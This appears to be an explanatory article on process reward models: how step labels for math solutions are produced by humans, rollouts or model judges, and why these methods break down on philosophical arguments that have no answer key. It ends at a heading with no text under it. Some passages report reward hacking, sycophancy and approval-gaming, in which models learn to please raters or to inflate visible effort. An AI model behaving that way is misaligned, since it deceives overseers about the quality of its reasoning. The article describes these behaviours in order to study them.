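# Why automatic step labeling for mathematical reasoning fails without ground truth

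## What step labels are for and what they are supposed to prevent

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores reasoning one step at a time. A step is any unit of written reasoning that a reader can judge separately, such as a line of a solution, or a premise or inference in an argument. The model learns from step labels, which are marks or scores for whether a step is right. Developers use it to rank candidate solutions to the same problem, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes another model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sources of step labels into human annotation, automated methods and mixtures of the two. Many of the automated methods were developed for mathematics, where a program can check a final answer or a formal derivation. Most philosophical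 writing contains nothing a program can check in this way.

Step labels are meant to catch faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and a model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. In the first step, the model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. The second step makes no sense. The model writes that the man goes out "6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", but it still multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

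Outcome supervision gives training feedback only on the final result, so this solution earns full marks despite its nonsensical second step. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so the first step gets a good label and the second a bad one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) scores a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's step scores: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the model's probability that the step is correct. If a PRM gave the two mask steps 0.98 and 0.10, the solution would score 0.098 and rank below a soundly reasoned solution that also ended in 12.

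### The original case for labeling steps

The simplest reason to label steps is that checking only answers rewards bad reasoning when it reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained one version of their model on final answers and another to imitate human-written solutions. The two got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among the problems they got right, though, human annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. These figures are uncertain. The 19.8% is an average over annotators, and it falls to 7.9% if we count only solutions that both annotators faulted and rises to 31.7% if we count those that at least one did.

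The mismatch is worse on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), human experts marked the first wrong step in a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions. Among the solutions with correct answers, 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assessed every step in 1,000 solutions from a small model. They found that 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were right, so a reward based on the answer would have wrongly penalized about half the steps in those wrong-answer solutions.

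The problem persists in stronger models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for solutions that reached the correct answer by guessing, numerical search or a half-remembered formula when the question called for a derivation. A panel of models flagged such shortcuts in between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from eleven models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Compared with expert labels, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. False alarms could therefore account for most of the lowest figure, but not the highest.

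One of their examples also shows a limit of step labels. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the size of the primes, tested the odd numbers nearby and found all six. No step in the search is false, so a labeler who marks steps only as correct or incorrect would not flag any of them, even though the solution never uses the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

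The other reason for process supervision is that nobody can check some results. In *Supervise process, not outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for Ought, an organization that was building an AI research assistant, argued that outcome data is expensive or impossible to gather for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. People already trust some work because of its method. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched earlier copies do it. Process supervision would extend this trust to machines, since the overseer rewards a step because she can see why it is the right thing to do. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried about safety, because any measurable outcome is a stand-in that does not fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good", and a capable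 enough system will end up exploiting the difference.

Uesato and colleagues made a similar case but acknowledged that process feedback requires someone who understands the task well enough to judge its steps. Engineers can optimize a chip layout for power consumption and area without knowing why the result works, but they would need detailed expert knowledge to judge the design process. The researchers' rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Philosophy clearly has no such measure, so it would need process feedback, but the understanding required to judge its steps is hard to acquire.

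Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI recruited people to label steps in model-written math solutions and released the result as PRM800K, about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A step counted as positive if it was correct, easy to verify and moved toward the solution, as neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and as negative otherwise. In the main phase, labelers stopped at the first negative step. To join that phase, a labeler had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The PRM trained on these labels picked a solution with the correct final answer on 78.2% of the test problems, ahead of both a majority vote and a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had different training data, but a smaller experiment on matched data gave the same ranking.

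So process supervision did better even when judged by outcomes. The labelers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to repeat the procedure in philosophy.

### Why a single verdict on an essay invites gaming

A philosophical essay has no correct answer to check against, and the simplest training signal is one overall grade from a reader. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without improving what its designers wanted the score to measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sycophancy, where a model learns to tell users what they want to hear because human raters have rewarded it for doing so. Reward hacking is called approval-gaming when the score is an evaluator's approval.

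A single grade encourages approval-gaming because it applies to every sentence alike. If an essay shifts the meaning of a word partway through and the reader misses it, or notices but likes the prose, training reinforces the shift along with everything else. A confident tone, a weak objection raised only to be refuted, or a conclusion the reader already held may raise the grade as much as a better argument would, and some of these are much easier to learn than good philosophical reasoning. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics, where a model whose whole solution received one rubric score learned to rewrite and re-check its work repeatedly because visible effort raised the score.

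Step labels should help, because a reader who has to mark each step separately is more likely to notice what is wrong with it. But the model still has an incentive to make each step look good to the rater. The method that Farquhar and colleagues studied trains a model on an overseer's approval of each action, with no credit for later rewards. This removes the incentive for schemes that take several steps to succeed, but not the incentive to make each single step look good.

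### Three things a step label can mean

Whether step labels improve on a grade therefore depends on what it means to mark a step as right. Ground truth, which the essay lacks, is a standard of correctness that does not depend on the opinion of whoever assigns the label. Its most convenient form is an answer key, a stored set of correct final answers that a program can check completed solutions against. Ground truth can also exist without an answer key, since a proof is valid or invalid regardless of what its grader thinks. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewards for final answers do not apply to theorem proving, where there may be no final number to match.

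A label may mean that the step is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context.

A label may instead mean that the step is promising, so that reasoning continued from it tends to reach a correct result. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a PRM, which judges the current step, from a "value model", which estimates the chance of success from that point on. However, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some of the literature defines PRMs as value functions. Completing a partial solution many times and counting the correct results produces labels that measure promise.

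Or a label may mean only that an evaluator accepted the step.

The face-mask solution shows how these can differ. Its second step is incorrect but leads straight to the right answer, and a hurried marker who knows that the answer is 12 might well accept it. Conversely, most attempts that continue from a correct first step in a difficult proof may fail, and a conscientious reader may reject a true step because she cannot follow it.

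In practice the data sets mix these meanings. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, which they defined as a step that is incorrect or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless the solver undoes it. A step can therefore fail on correctness or on promise, and the annotator judges both. A label in PRM800K records whether a screened annotator who had seen the answer accepted the step.

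In mathematics, a reward model trained only on whether final answers are right can still learn to judge individual steps. Uesato and colleagues trained such a model and found that its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suggest that recognizing a correct step may be easier for a model than working out the answer, and that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong result. They warned against expecting the same in other domains, where bad behavior can help win a good rating, as when a system manipulates a user into reporting more satisfaction.

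Correctness, promise and acceptance go together in mathematics for fairly ordinary reasons. Wrong steps tend to produce wrong answers, the right answers are already on record, and a labeler who doubts a line can rework it. Each way of labeling steps relies on some of these conditions. Before using one in philosophy, we have to ask which conditions it needs and what its labels measure when those conditions are missing.

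### Dividing a philosophical argument into steps

The labeling task is to divide an argument into steps and give each step a label that a PRM can learn from. The argument might be this one about free will: "A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not to blame for the crash, because she could not have stopped. If determinism is true, everything anyone does follows from the distant past and the laws of nature, so no one could ever have done otherwise. Therefore, if determinism is true, no one is to blame for anything."

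In mathematics, dividing a solution into steps is close to automatic. Zhang and colleagues cut solutions at blank lines, and Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. If a program cuts the free-will argument at its full stops, it gets three steps, but they are hard to label. The argument depends mostly on the principle that people are to blame only for what they could have avoided, which the text doesn't state. Someone has to add it, and a stronger or weaker wording may get a different label. The opening claim about the driver appeals to intuition, so it is unclear whether "correct" means that she is blameless or that most readers would agree that she is.

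The word "could" causes more trouble because it can be used in two senses. The driver could not have stopped even if she had tried. Determinism implies that no one could have done otherwise given exactly the same past, which leaves open that a person would have done otherwise had she tried. If the argument depends on switching between these senses, each sentence may be acceptable in its own sense, and the fault is in the move from one to the other. To label that fault, an annotator would first have to make the definition of "could" a step.

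If the labeler adds the missing principle and fixes one meaning for "could", the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. Philosophers still dispute whether it is also sound, meaning that its premises are true as well. The definition of an erroneous step in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* combines both tests in one label, which is reasonable when a labeler can carry out both. Here she can test whether the conclusion follows, but she has to rely on her own or somebody else's judgment about whether the principle about blame is true. There may be a fact of the matter about blame, but nobody can consult it, so it can't serve as ground truth. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), defines conceptual research by the methods available for evaluating it, and he calls "humans think about it" a comparatively underpowered way to evaluate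 anything.

Mathematical labelers also save a lot of work by following the convention of stopping at the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* justifies this on the grounds that correctness may become ambiguous after that point. In a philosophical argument, the labeler has to continue past a disputed premise, because a reader who rejects the premise can still see that the conclusion follows from it, and the author may later defend the same conclusion on separate grounds. The labeler therefore has to record what each step depends on as well as whether it is right.

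## Labeling mathematical steps by completing the solution and checking the answer

A program can label the steps of a mathematical solution without anyone reading them if it has the correct final answer. It cuts the solution off after a step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completions reach that answer. The step gets a good label if the model often succeeds and a bad one if it never does. The method needs computing time instead of paid labelers, and it has produced sets of step labels larger than the human-labeled PRM800K.

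### Four steps, eight completions each

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the version that much of the later work builds on. A program splits a written solution into steps and cuts the text after step t. It gives the problem and the first t steps to a completer, a model that carries the reasoning on to a final answer. Each continuation is a rollout, and the completer samples N of them at random, so they differ. The program then compares the final answer of each rollout with the answer key. The soft estimate for the step is the share that match:

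c_t = (rollouts from step t that reach the correct answer) / N

A step's hard estimate is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. The program labels every step this way, and the PRM learns to predict the labels.

Suppose the problem is: "A rectangle is twice as long as it is wide, and its perimeter is 36. What is its area?" The answer key contains 72. A model writes a four-step solution, and the completer produces eight rollouts after each step.

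| Step | Text | Correct rollouts | Soft estimate | Hard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the width be w, so the length is 2w. | 7/8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | The perimeter is 2(w + 2w) = 6w, so 6w = 36. | 6/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | So w = 8. | 0/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The area is 8 × 16 = 128. | 0/8 | 0 | 0 |

The labels put the mistake in step 3, where the width should be 6. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but their soft estimates fall below 1 because the completer made mistakes in three of the rollouts. The multiplication in step 4 is correct, but the step scores 0 because it uses the wrong width. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues discarded every step after the first one labeled wrong.

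Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to value a position by playing on from it many times. But unlike a position in Go, which is good only insofar as it leads to wins, a line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes after it. They acknowledged that their definition adds some noise, but found that the labels could still train a useful PRM. Using that PRM to choose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model gave a correct answer on 47.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote.

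### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Sampling eight rollouts after each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that needs fewer rollouts. It starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and uses binary search to find only the first error. It cuts the solution in the middle and samples k rollouts from there. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until a single step remains.

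In the rectangle example, the first cut comes after step 2, where six rollouts succeed, so the error must come later. The second cut comes after step 3, where none succeeds, so step 3 is the first error. The search takes 16 rollouts instead of 32. For a solution of M steps, the number of rollouts falls from O(kM) to O(k log M), so it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of the number itself. A solution in 16 pieces needs about four cuts. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches the wrong ones for errors. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labeling every step separately.

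The search depends on the assumption that a rollout can't recover from a wrong step. If even one rollout from the midpoint reaches the correct answer despite a mistake in the first half, the program searches only the second half from then on and misses that mistake.

Luo and colleagues also stopped splitting solutions at line breaks and treated any run of consecutive text as a step. They suspected that a PRM doesn't need splits that make sense to a reader. This can work because the program labels a step by completing the solution from that point and checking the answer, without examining the step's content, so it can label half an equation as easily as a whole one. But a person labeling the free-will argument has to decide what the steps are before she can start.

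The PRM trained on these labels helped a version of Gemini Pro solve 69.4% of the competition problems, up from 51%. Most of that gain came from voting, since a plain majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%.

### Wrong steps that pass and correct steps that fail

The completer in the rectangle example never recovered from the error in step 3, but a better one might. Suppose that in two of the eight rollouts it checks the width of 8 against the perimeter, gets 48 instead of 36, changes the width to 6 and reaches the correct answer, 72. Step 3 then has a soft estimate of 2/8 and a hard estimate of 1, so a false statement enters the training data as a correct step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case in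 which the sixth step of a solution contains an obvious error and the completer still reaches the right answer.

Hard problems produce the opposite mistake. For example, a solution to the problem of counting the ways to cover a chessboard with 32 dominoes may begin by correctly observing that every domino covers one black square and one white square. A small model may never get from there to the answer, 12,988,816. If all eight rollouts fail, the correct observation scores 0/8 and is labeled as a bad step.

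With more rollouts, the hard estimate rejects fewer correct steps but passes more wrong ones. If the completer repairs a wrong step with probability p on each attempt, the hard estimate passes the step with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, that is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and sixteen all fail with probability 44%. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard estimate matched their labels on 86% of the steps with four rollouts but less often with more, which they attributed to wrong steps passing.

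The soft estimate c_t replaces the all-or-nothing rule with an estimate of the probability that this completer will reach the recorded answer from this point. It still doesn't measure whether the step is correct. A value of 2/8 could come from a false step that the completer sometimes repairs or from a true step in a problem that it seldom solves. A different completer may also give the same step a different label.

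In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of completer affects the labels. They ran four models as completers on the ProcessBench solutions, with eight rollouts per step, and compared the first error indicated by the rollouts with the first error marked by experts. They also had each model try each problem 16 times from scratch to see how often it could solve it. Labels that put the error too early came mostly from problems that the completer rarely solved. For the more capable Qwen model they examined, labels that put the error too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, because it could correct the error. For a Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly.

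To deal with this, Luo and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each training problem and discarded the problems that the model always or never got right. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes the problems that are too hard for the model. Wang and colleagues found that a completer gave much worse labels when its training data left out the problems it had to complete, and they concluded that a completer should be trained on those problems first. The method therefore works best on problems that the completer can already solve some of the time, and is least informative about reasoning on problems it cannot solve.

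### Rollout labels compared with judges and people

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team first used rollout labels and were disappointed by the results. They then compared sources of step labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. They labeled 860,000 model-written solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a model judge, a language model asked to assess each step. They also trained on the published rollout labels from *Math-Shepherd* and the human labels in PRM800K.

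In ProcessBench, a labeler must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that approves every step scores zero. The last column of the table shows results from a different test, in which the PRM picks one of eight solutions and scores a point if its final answer is right.

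| Source of the labels | Training examples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Grade-school problems, F1 | Omni-MATH olympiad problems, F1 | Correct answers when picking one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
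| Human labelers, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels produced the PRM best at finding errors, from the smallest data set. That comparison is loose, because PRM800K, the human-labeled set, contains different solutions to different problems. The two middle rows are better evidence because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. There, the judge's labels led to a score 6.4 points higher than the rollout labels did. The rollout labels gave better results on grade-school problems but much worse results on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on them found the right error in 12.1% of the flawed solutions and approved only 54.4% of the correct ones.

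The order is nearly reversed when the PRM has to pick a solution. The new rollout labels did best and the human labels did worse than the judge's, although none of the four matched a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Picking a solution depends on judging how likely its steps are to lead to the right answer, which is what rollout labels measure, while finding the first error depends on judging whether each step is correct. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues reported that their labels beat PRM800K, since they tested PRMs by the answers they picked. They attributed the result instead to their data set being four times as large and better matched to the models they were using.

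The two differ most clearly on solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each PRM could find the faulty step in the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels did so in 3.8% of cases on average, and the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. So rollout labels are weakest on the cases that step labels were meant to catch, such as the face-mask solution.

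The meaning of the label also affects how to use the scores. Multiplying step scores makes sense if each one is the probability that the step is correct. It makes much less sense if each is the probability of eventual success, because every score then already accounts for the rest of the solution. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score helped PRMs trained on rollout labels pick better solutions, but made PRMs trained on human or judge labels pick worse ones.

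Researchers disagree about whether soft or hard labels are better. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels, while Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference in their raw data but a clear advantage for hard labels once they had removed doubtful examples. Their explanation is that a correct step gets a soft label below the maximum whenever the rest of the problem is difficult.

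Zhang and colleagues removed doubtful examples by consensus filtering, which kept a solution in the training set only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, and a PRM trained on them clearly beat one trained on the rollout labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. They then filtered a larger set of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger model that had served as the judge scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors directly. The PRM may have outperformed the judge partly because the judge and the rollouts make different mistakes, so agreement between them is better evidence than either alone. But only the rollouts use the answer key, and without one, the judge's labels could be checked only against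 another model's labels.

### Later repairs

Several groups have tried to remove the effect of the completer's ability from the label. Ding and colleagues divide the soft estimate by the completer's success rate when it solves the problem from scratch, and cap the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time unaided and 3/8 of the time after a given step, the corrected estimate is 0.375/0.40, or 0.94, which suggests that the step did little harm. They apply this correction near the apparent first error, where the rollouts are least reliable, and keep hard labels for earlier steps. They also label steps only on problems that the completer usually solves.

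Their PRM, trained on 197,000 examples labeled this way, averaged 59.1 across the four parts of ProcessBench, above the 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels. Its lead came from the two easier parts. On the olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench, it found more of the errors but approved only 47.8% of the correct solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels approved 87.3%.

Sun and colleagues also divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from scratch, and mark the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. This would catch the repaired error in the rectangle example. If the completer solves the problem 7/8 of the time from scratch and 2/8 of the time after step 3, the ratio is 0.29. It can't help with the dominoes if the completer never finds the answer, because the ratio is then 0/0. Their program keeps sampling until it has more than ten correct rollouts,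 which works only if the completer sometimes succeeds.

*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) labels a step by how it changes the chance of success. The hard estimate gives the same label to a step that raises the chance from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, because some rollouts succeed after both. Labels based on the change can distinguish them. Xiong and colleagues use these labels to train a judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, and they reward it when the verdict matches the label. This trains the judge to predict rollout results, though its reasons may read like an assessment of the logic.

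Other repairs address sampling error. A step with a true success rate of 50% will get two or fewer correct rollouts out of eight about one time in seven. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, therefore start with six rollouts and add more, up to 32, where the estimate is still uncertain. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) keeps the number of rollouts in the training data, so that the PRM learns from "K successes out of N" and does not treat a ratio from a few samples as the exact probability. Both methods give a better estimate of the completer's chance of success, but even a perfect estimate would not establish whether the step is correct.

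*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (October 2026) shows that even near the end of a solution, a new completion can change whether the answer is correct. When a model kept the first 90% of its reasoning on a mathematics problem and finished it again, some continuations of correct solutions came out wrong, and some continuations of incorrect solutions came out right. The paper argues that even a perfect check of the final answer gives a dubious reward when the model has guessed from inconclusive reasoning.

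### Process rewards "without process labels"

Some methods skip the rollouts but still need ground truth, though their descriptions can suggest otherwise. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan et al., 2024) describes one such method, and *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, or PRIME (Cui et al., 2025), develops it further. The rewards are called implicit because nobody labels the steps. Developers train a model on whole solutions marked right or wrong, then score each step by comparing the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model assign to its text. Xiong and colleagues point out that such a PRM learns from outcome data alone, and in mathematics the marks on whole solutions come from the answer key.

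The two PRMs that Cui and colleagues released scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench in tests by Zhang and colleagues, far below the PRM trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that these two PRMs, and one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels, scored the final step of a solution lowest in more than 40% of cases. The final step usually states the answer, so these models seem to have learned largely to grade answers.

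*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler rule, which gives every step the same label as the final answer, right or wrong. All four steps of the rectangle solution would be labeled wrong, including the two correct ones, and both steps of the face-mask solution would be labeled right. To reduce the effect of incorrect labels, the PRM divides its prediction for each step among "right", "wrong" and a buffer for uncertain cases. When a step is labeled right, training pushes the sum of "right" and the buffer toward 1, so the model can put a doubtful step in the buffer without a penalty. Training randomly removes the buffer some of the time, because the model could otherwise use it for everything. The last step has no buffer and counts for more.

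This PRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on rollout labels for the same problems scored 28.9, so crude labels with an allowance for error beat labels that took more compute to produce but had no such allowance. The gap between this PRM and the one trained on human labels, which scored 56.5, is harder to interpret. This PRM's score fell from 49.1 with a fifth of the data to 41.7 with two fifths, then rose to 53.0 with all of it, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

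The full title of *FreePRM* accurately describes its training as "without ground truth process labels". It removes the step labels from the *Math-Shepherd* data but keeps the answers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also labels a whole solution by whether its final answer is correct. It assumes that a solution is correct only if all its steps are, though it acknowledges exceptions. These methods work as well as they do because wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, and the answer key shows which answers are wrong.

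### What the answer key contributes

In all of these methods, a model writes the solution. A model also produces any rollouts, and its abilities determine how many succeed. In consensus filtering, a model gives the second opinion too. The problem comes from outside the models, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning is correct. If every model involved accepts a wrong conclusion, only the answer key can show that it is wrong.

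Writing about rewards in general, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when a program checks answers, human influence remains in each task's target answer, even if nobody reads the model's work. They warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Luo and colleagues list the need for recorded answers as a limitation of OmegaPRM and say the method would have to change to suit open-ended tasks.

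The procedure fails on the free-will argument because there is no answer key. A program can cut the argument off after the sentence about the driver, and a completer can write eight continuations. Perhaps five conclude that determinism would leave no one to blame and three that it would not. In mathematics, the program would then check these conclusions against the key and compute c_t, which would be 5/8 or 3/8 depending on which conclusion the key listed. Writing a key for the free-will argument would mean settling the dispute that the argument is about. Developers can replace the key with something else, such as the majority conclusion, or skip answers and ask a model about each step directly. Either way, they lose the only input that does not come from the model's own judgment.

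## What happens when something else stands in for the answer key

The simplest way to run the rollout procedure on a philosophical question is to choose a conclusion and use it in place of the answer key. The program still gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The meaning of that number is easiest to see on a question such as Newcomb's problem, which has two main answers and a long history of disagreement.

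### A step that both sides can accept

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a party and published an article on it in 1969, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) prints Nozick's later statement of it. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly sets two boxes in front of you. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only Box 2, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. You choose after the being has made its prediction and either put the money in or left it out.

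| | Box 2 holds $1 million | Box 2 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Nozick gives an argument for each choice. The expected-utility argument weights each payoff by its probability given your choice. If the being is right with probability p, taking only Box 2 is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Taking only Box 2 is therefore worth more whenever p is above 0.5005. The dominance argument is that you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever Box 2 holds.

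A defense of taking both boxes might open with this step: "The boxes are already filled, so my choice cannot change their contents." Suppose the program cuts the argument there and a completer writes eight continuations. Five give the dominance argument and choose both boxes. The other three point out that people who take only Box 2 nearly always leave with $1 million, and choose one box. The soft estimate for the step is 5/8, or 0.625, if the stored answer is "take both" and 0.375 if it is "take one". The hard estimate is 1 under either key, because each answer appeared at least once. We should expect this when the completer often reaches both answers. If it chooses both boxes with probability 0.625, eight rollouts will include both answers 97.6% of the time.

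We can't tell from either number whether the step is right, and many one-boxers think it is. They usually accept evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain that it favors one box because taking one is strong evidence that you will get the million, even if your choice doesn't put the money there. Causal decision theory, which two-boxers usually accept, counts only what the act brings about. Price (2011) describes the dispute in roughly these terms, with two-boxers giving priority to their causal beliefs and one-boxers to their evidential ones. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing differently, arguing that someone who expects to take both boxes has no intelligible aim that would justify it. This argument also doesn't require the choice to affect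 the contents.

Nozick found much the same in letters from Gardner's readers. Of the first 148, 89 favored one box and 37 favored both. Many of the one-boxers objected that the dominance principle, which comes after the step about the filled boxes, applies only when the choice leaves the probabilities of the possible contents unchanged. A physicist, Mohan Kalelkar, questioned the step itself, suggesting that a closed box might be like an electron in the two-slit experiment, which has not definitely gone through one slit or the other. Nozick replied that someone could have been looking into Box 2 through a transparent back for a week, and that this seems to make no difference to the decision. A few other readers would consider causes that work backward in time. The step is therefore open to challenge, and a labeler cannot assess it by counting final answers without examining those challenges.

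### What the share of rollouts measures

Let a′ be the conclusion that the developer has chosen to store. The soft estimate now approximates this probability:

c_t ≈ P(the completer ends at a′, given the question and steps 1 to t)

In mathematics, this number was evidence about a step only because the stored answer was true. Here, the two sides disagree about whether a′ is true, so the number measures only how strongly the argument so far steers this completer toward a′.

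The share of completions that two-box also depends on the completer's existing bias. If it would two-box in two of eight attempts when given only the problem, the step about the filled boxes has raised the share from 0.25 to 0.625. If it would already two-box in five of eight attempts, the step has had no measurable effect. Labels based on the change in share, like those of Xiong and colleagues, would distinguish these cases, but they would still measure only how much the step moves the completer toward a′.

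Some researchers use rollouts to measure influence and describe them that way. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, wanted to know which sentences in a model's reasoning most affect its final answer. For each sentence they sampled 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They set aside replacements that meant much the same as the original, and compared the two distributions of final answers:

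importance = D_KL[ p(answers with a different sentence) ‖ p(answers with the original sentence) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Its formula does not use the correct answer. The researchers applied it to correct and incorrect solutions of ten mathematics problems and found that sentences setting out a plan or expressing doubt had more influence than sentences doing the calculations. A person checking the mathematics, however, would probably spend most of her time on the calculations.

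*Thought Branches* (2025) adds that models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so it also measures a sentence's effect using only the rollouts in which the idea never returns. The point about the filled boxes is so familiar that a completer would probably restate it soon after a program deleted it. A simple comparison could then assign the step almost no influence, even though the whole case for two-boxing depends on it.

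A step that almost nobody disputes can get opposite labels under opposite answer keys. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a man off a bridge into its path. The step is "If the right act is always the one that saves the most lives, then pushing him is right." Someone who accepts the first half can validly infer, by modus ponens, that pushing is right. Someone who is sure that pushing is wrong can use the same conditional to infer, also validly, by modus tollens, that the right act is not always the one that saves the most lives.

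Suppose the completer uses modus tollens in all eight rollouts. The conditional then gets 8/8 and a hard label of 1 if the stored answer is "pushing is wrong", but 0/8 and a hard label of 0 if it is "pushing is right". A completer that always used modus ponens would reverse both results. So hard estimation, which gave the Newcomb step a label of 1 under either key, can also give a good step a label of 0.

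The method also gives its highest scores to arguments that assume what they are supposed to prove. If an essay begins "Taking both boxes is the only rational choice", nearly every continuation will end in two-boxing, so the sentence will score close to 1 if the key is two-boxing. In mathematics, a solution that only stated the right answer would also score well, but its answer would be correct.

### Whose conclusion to store

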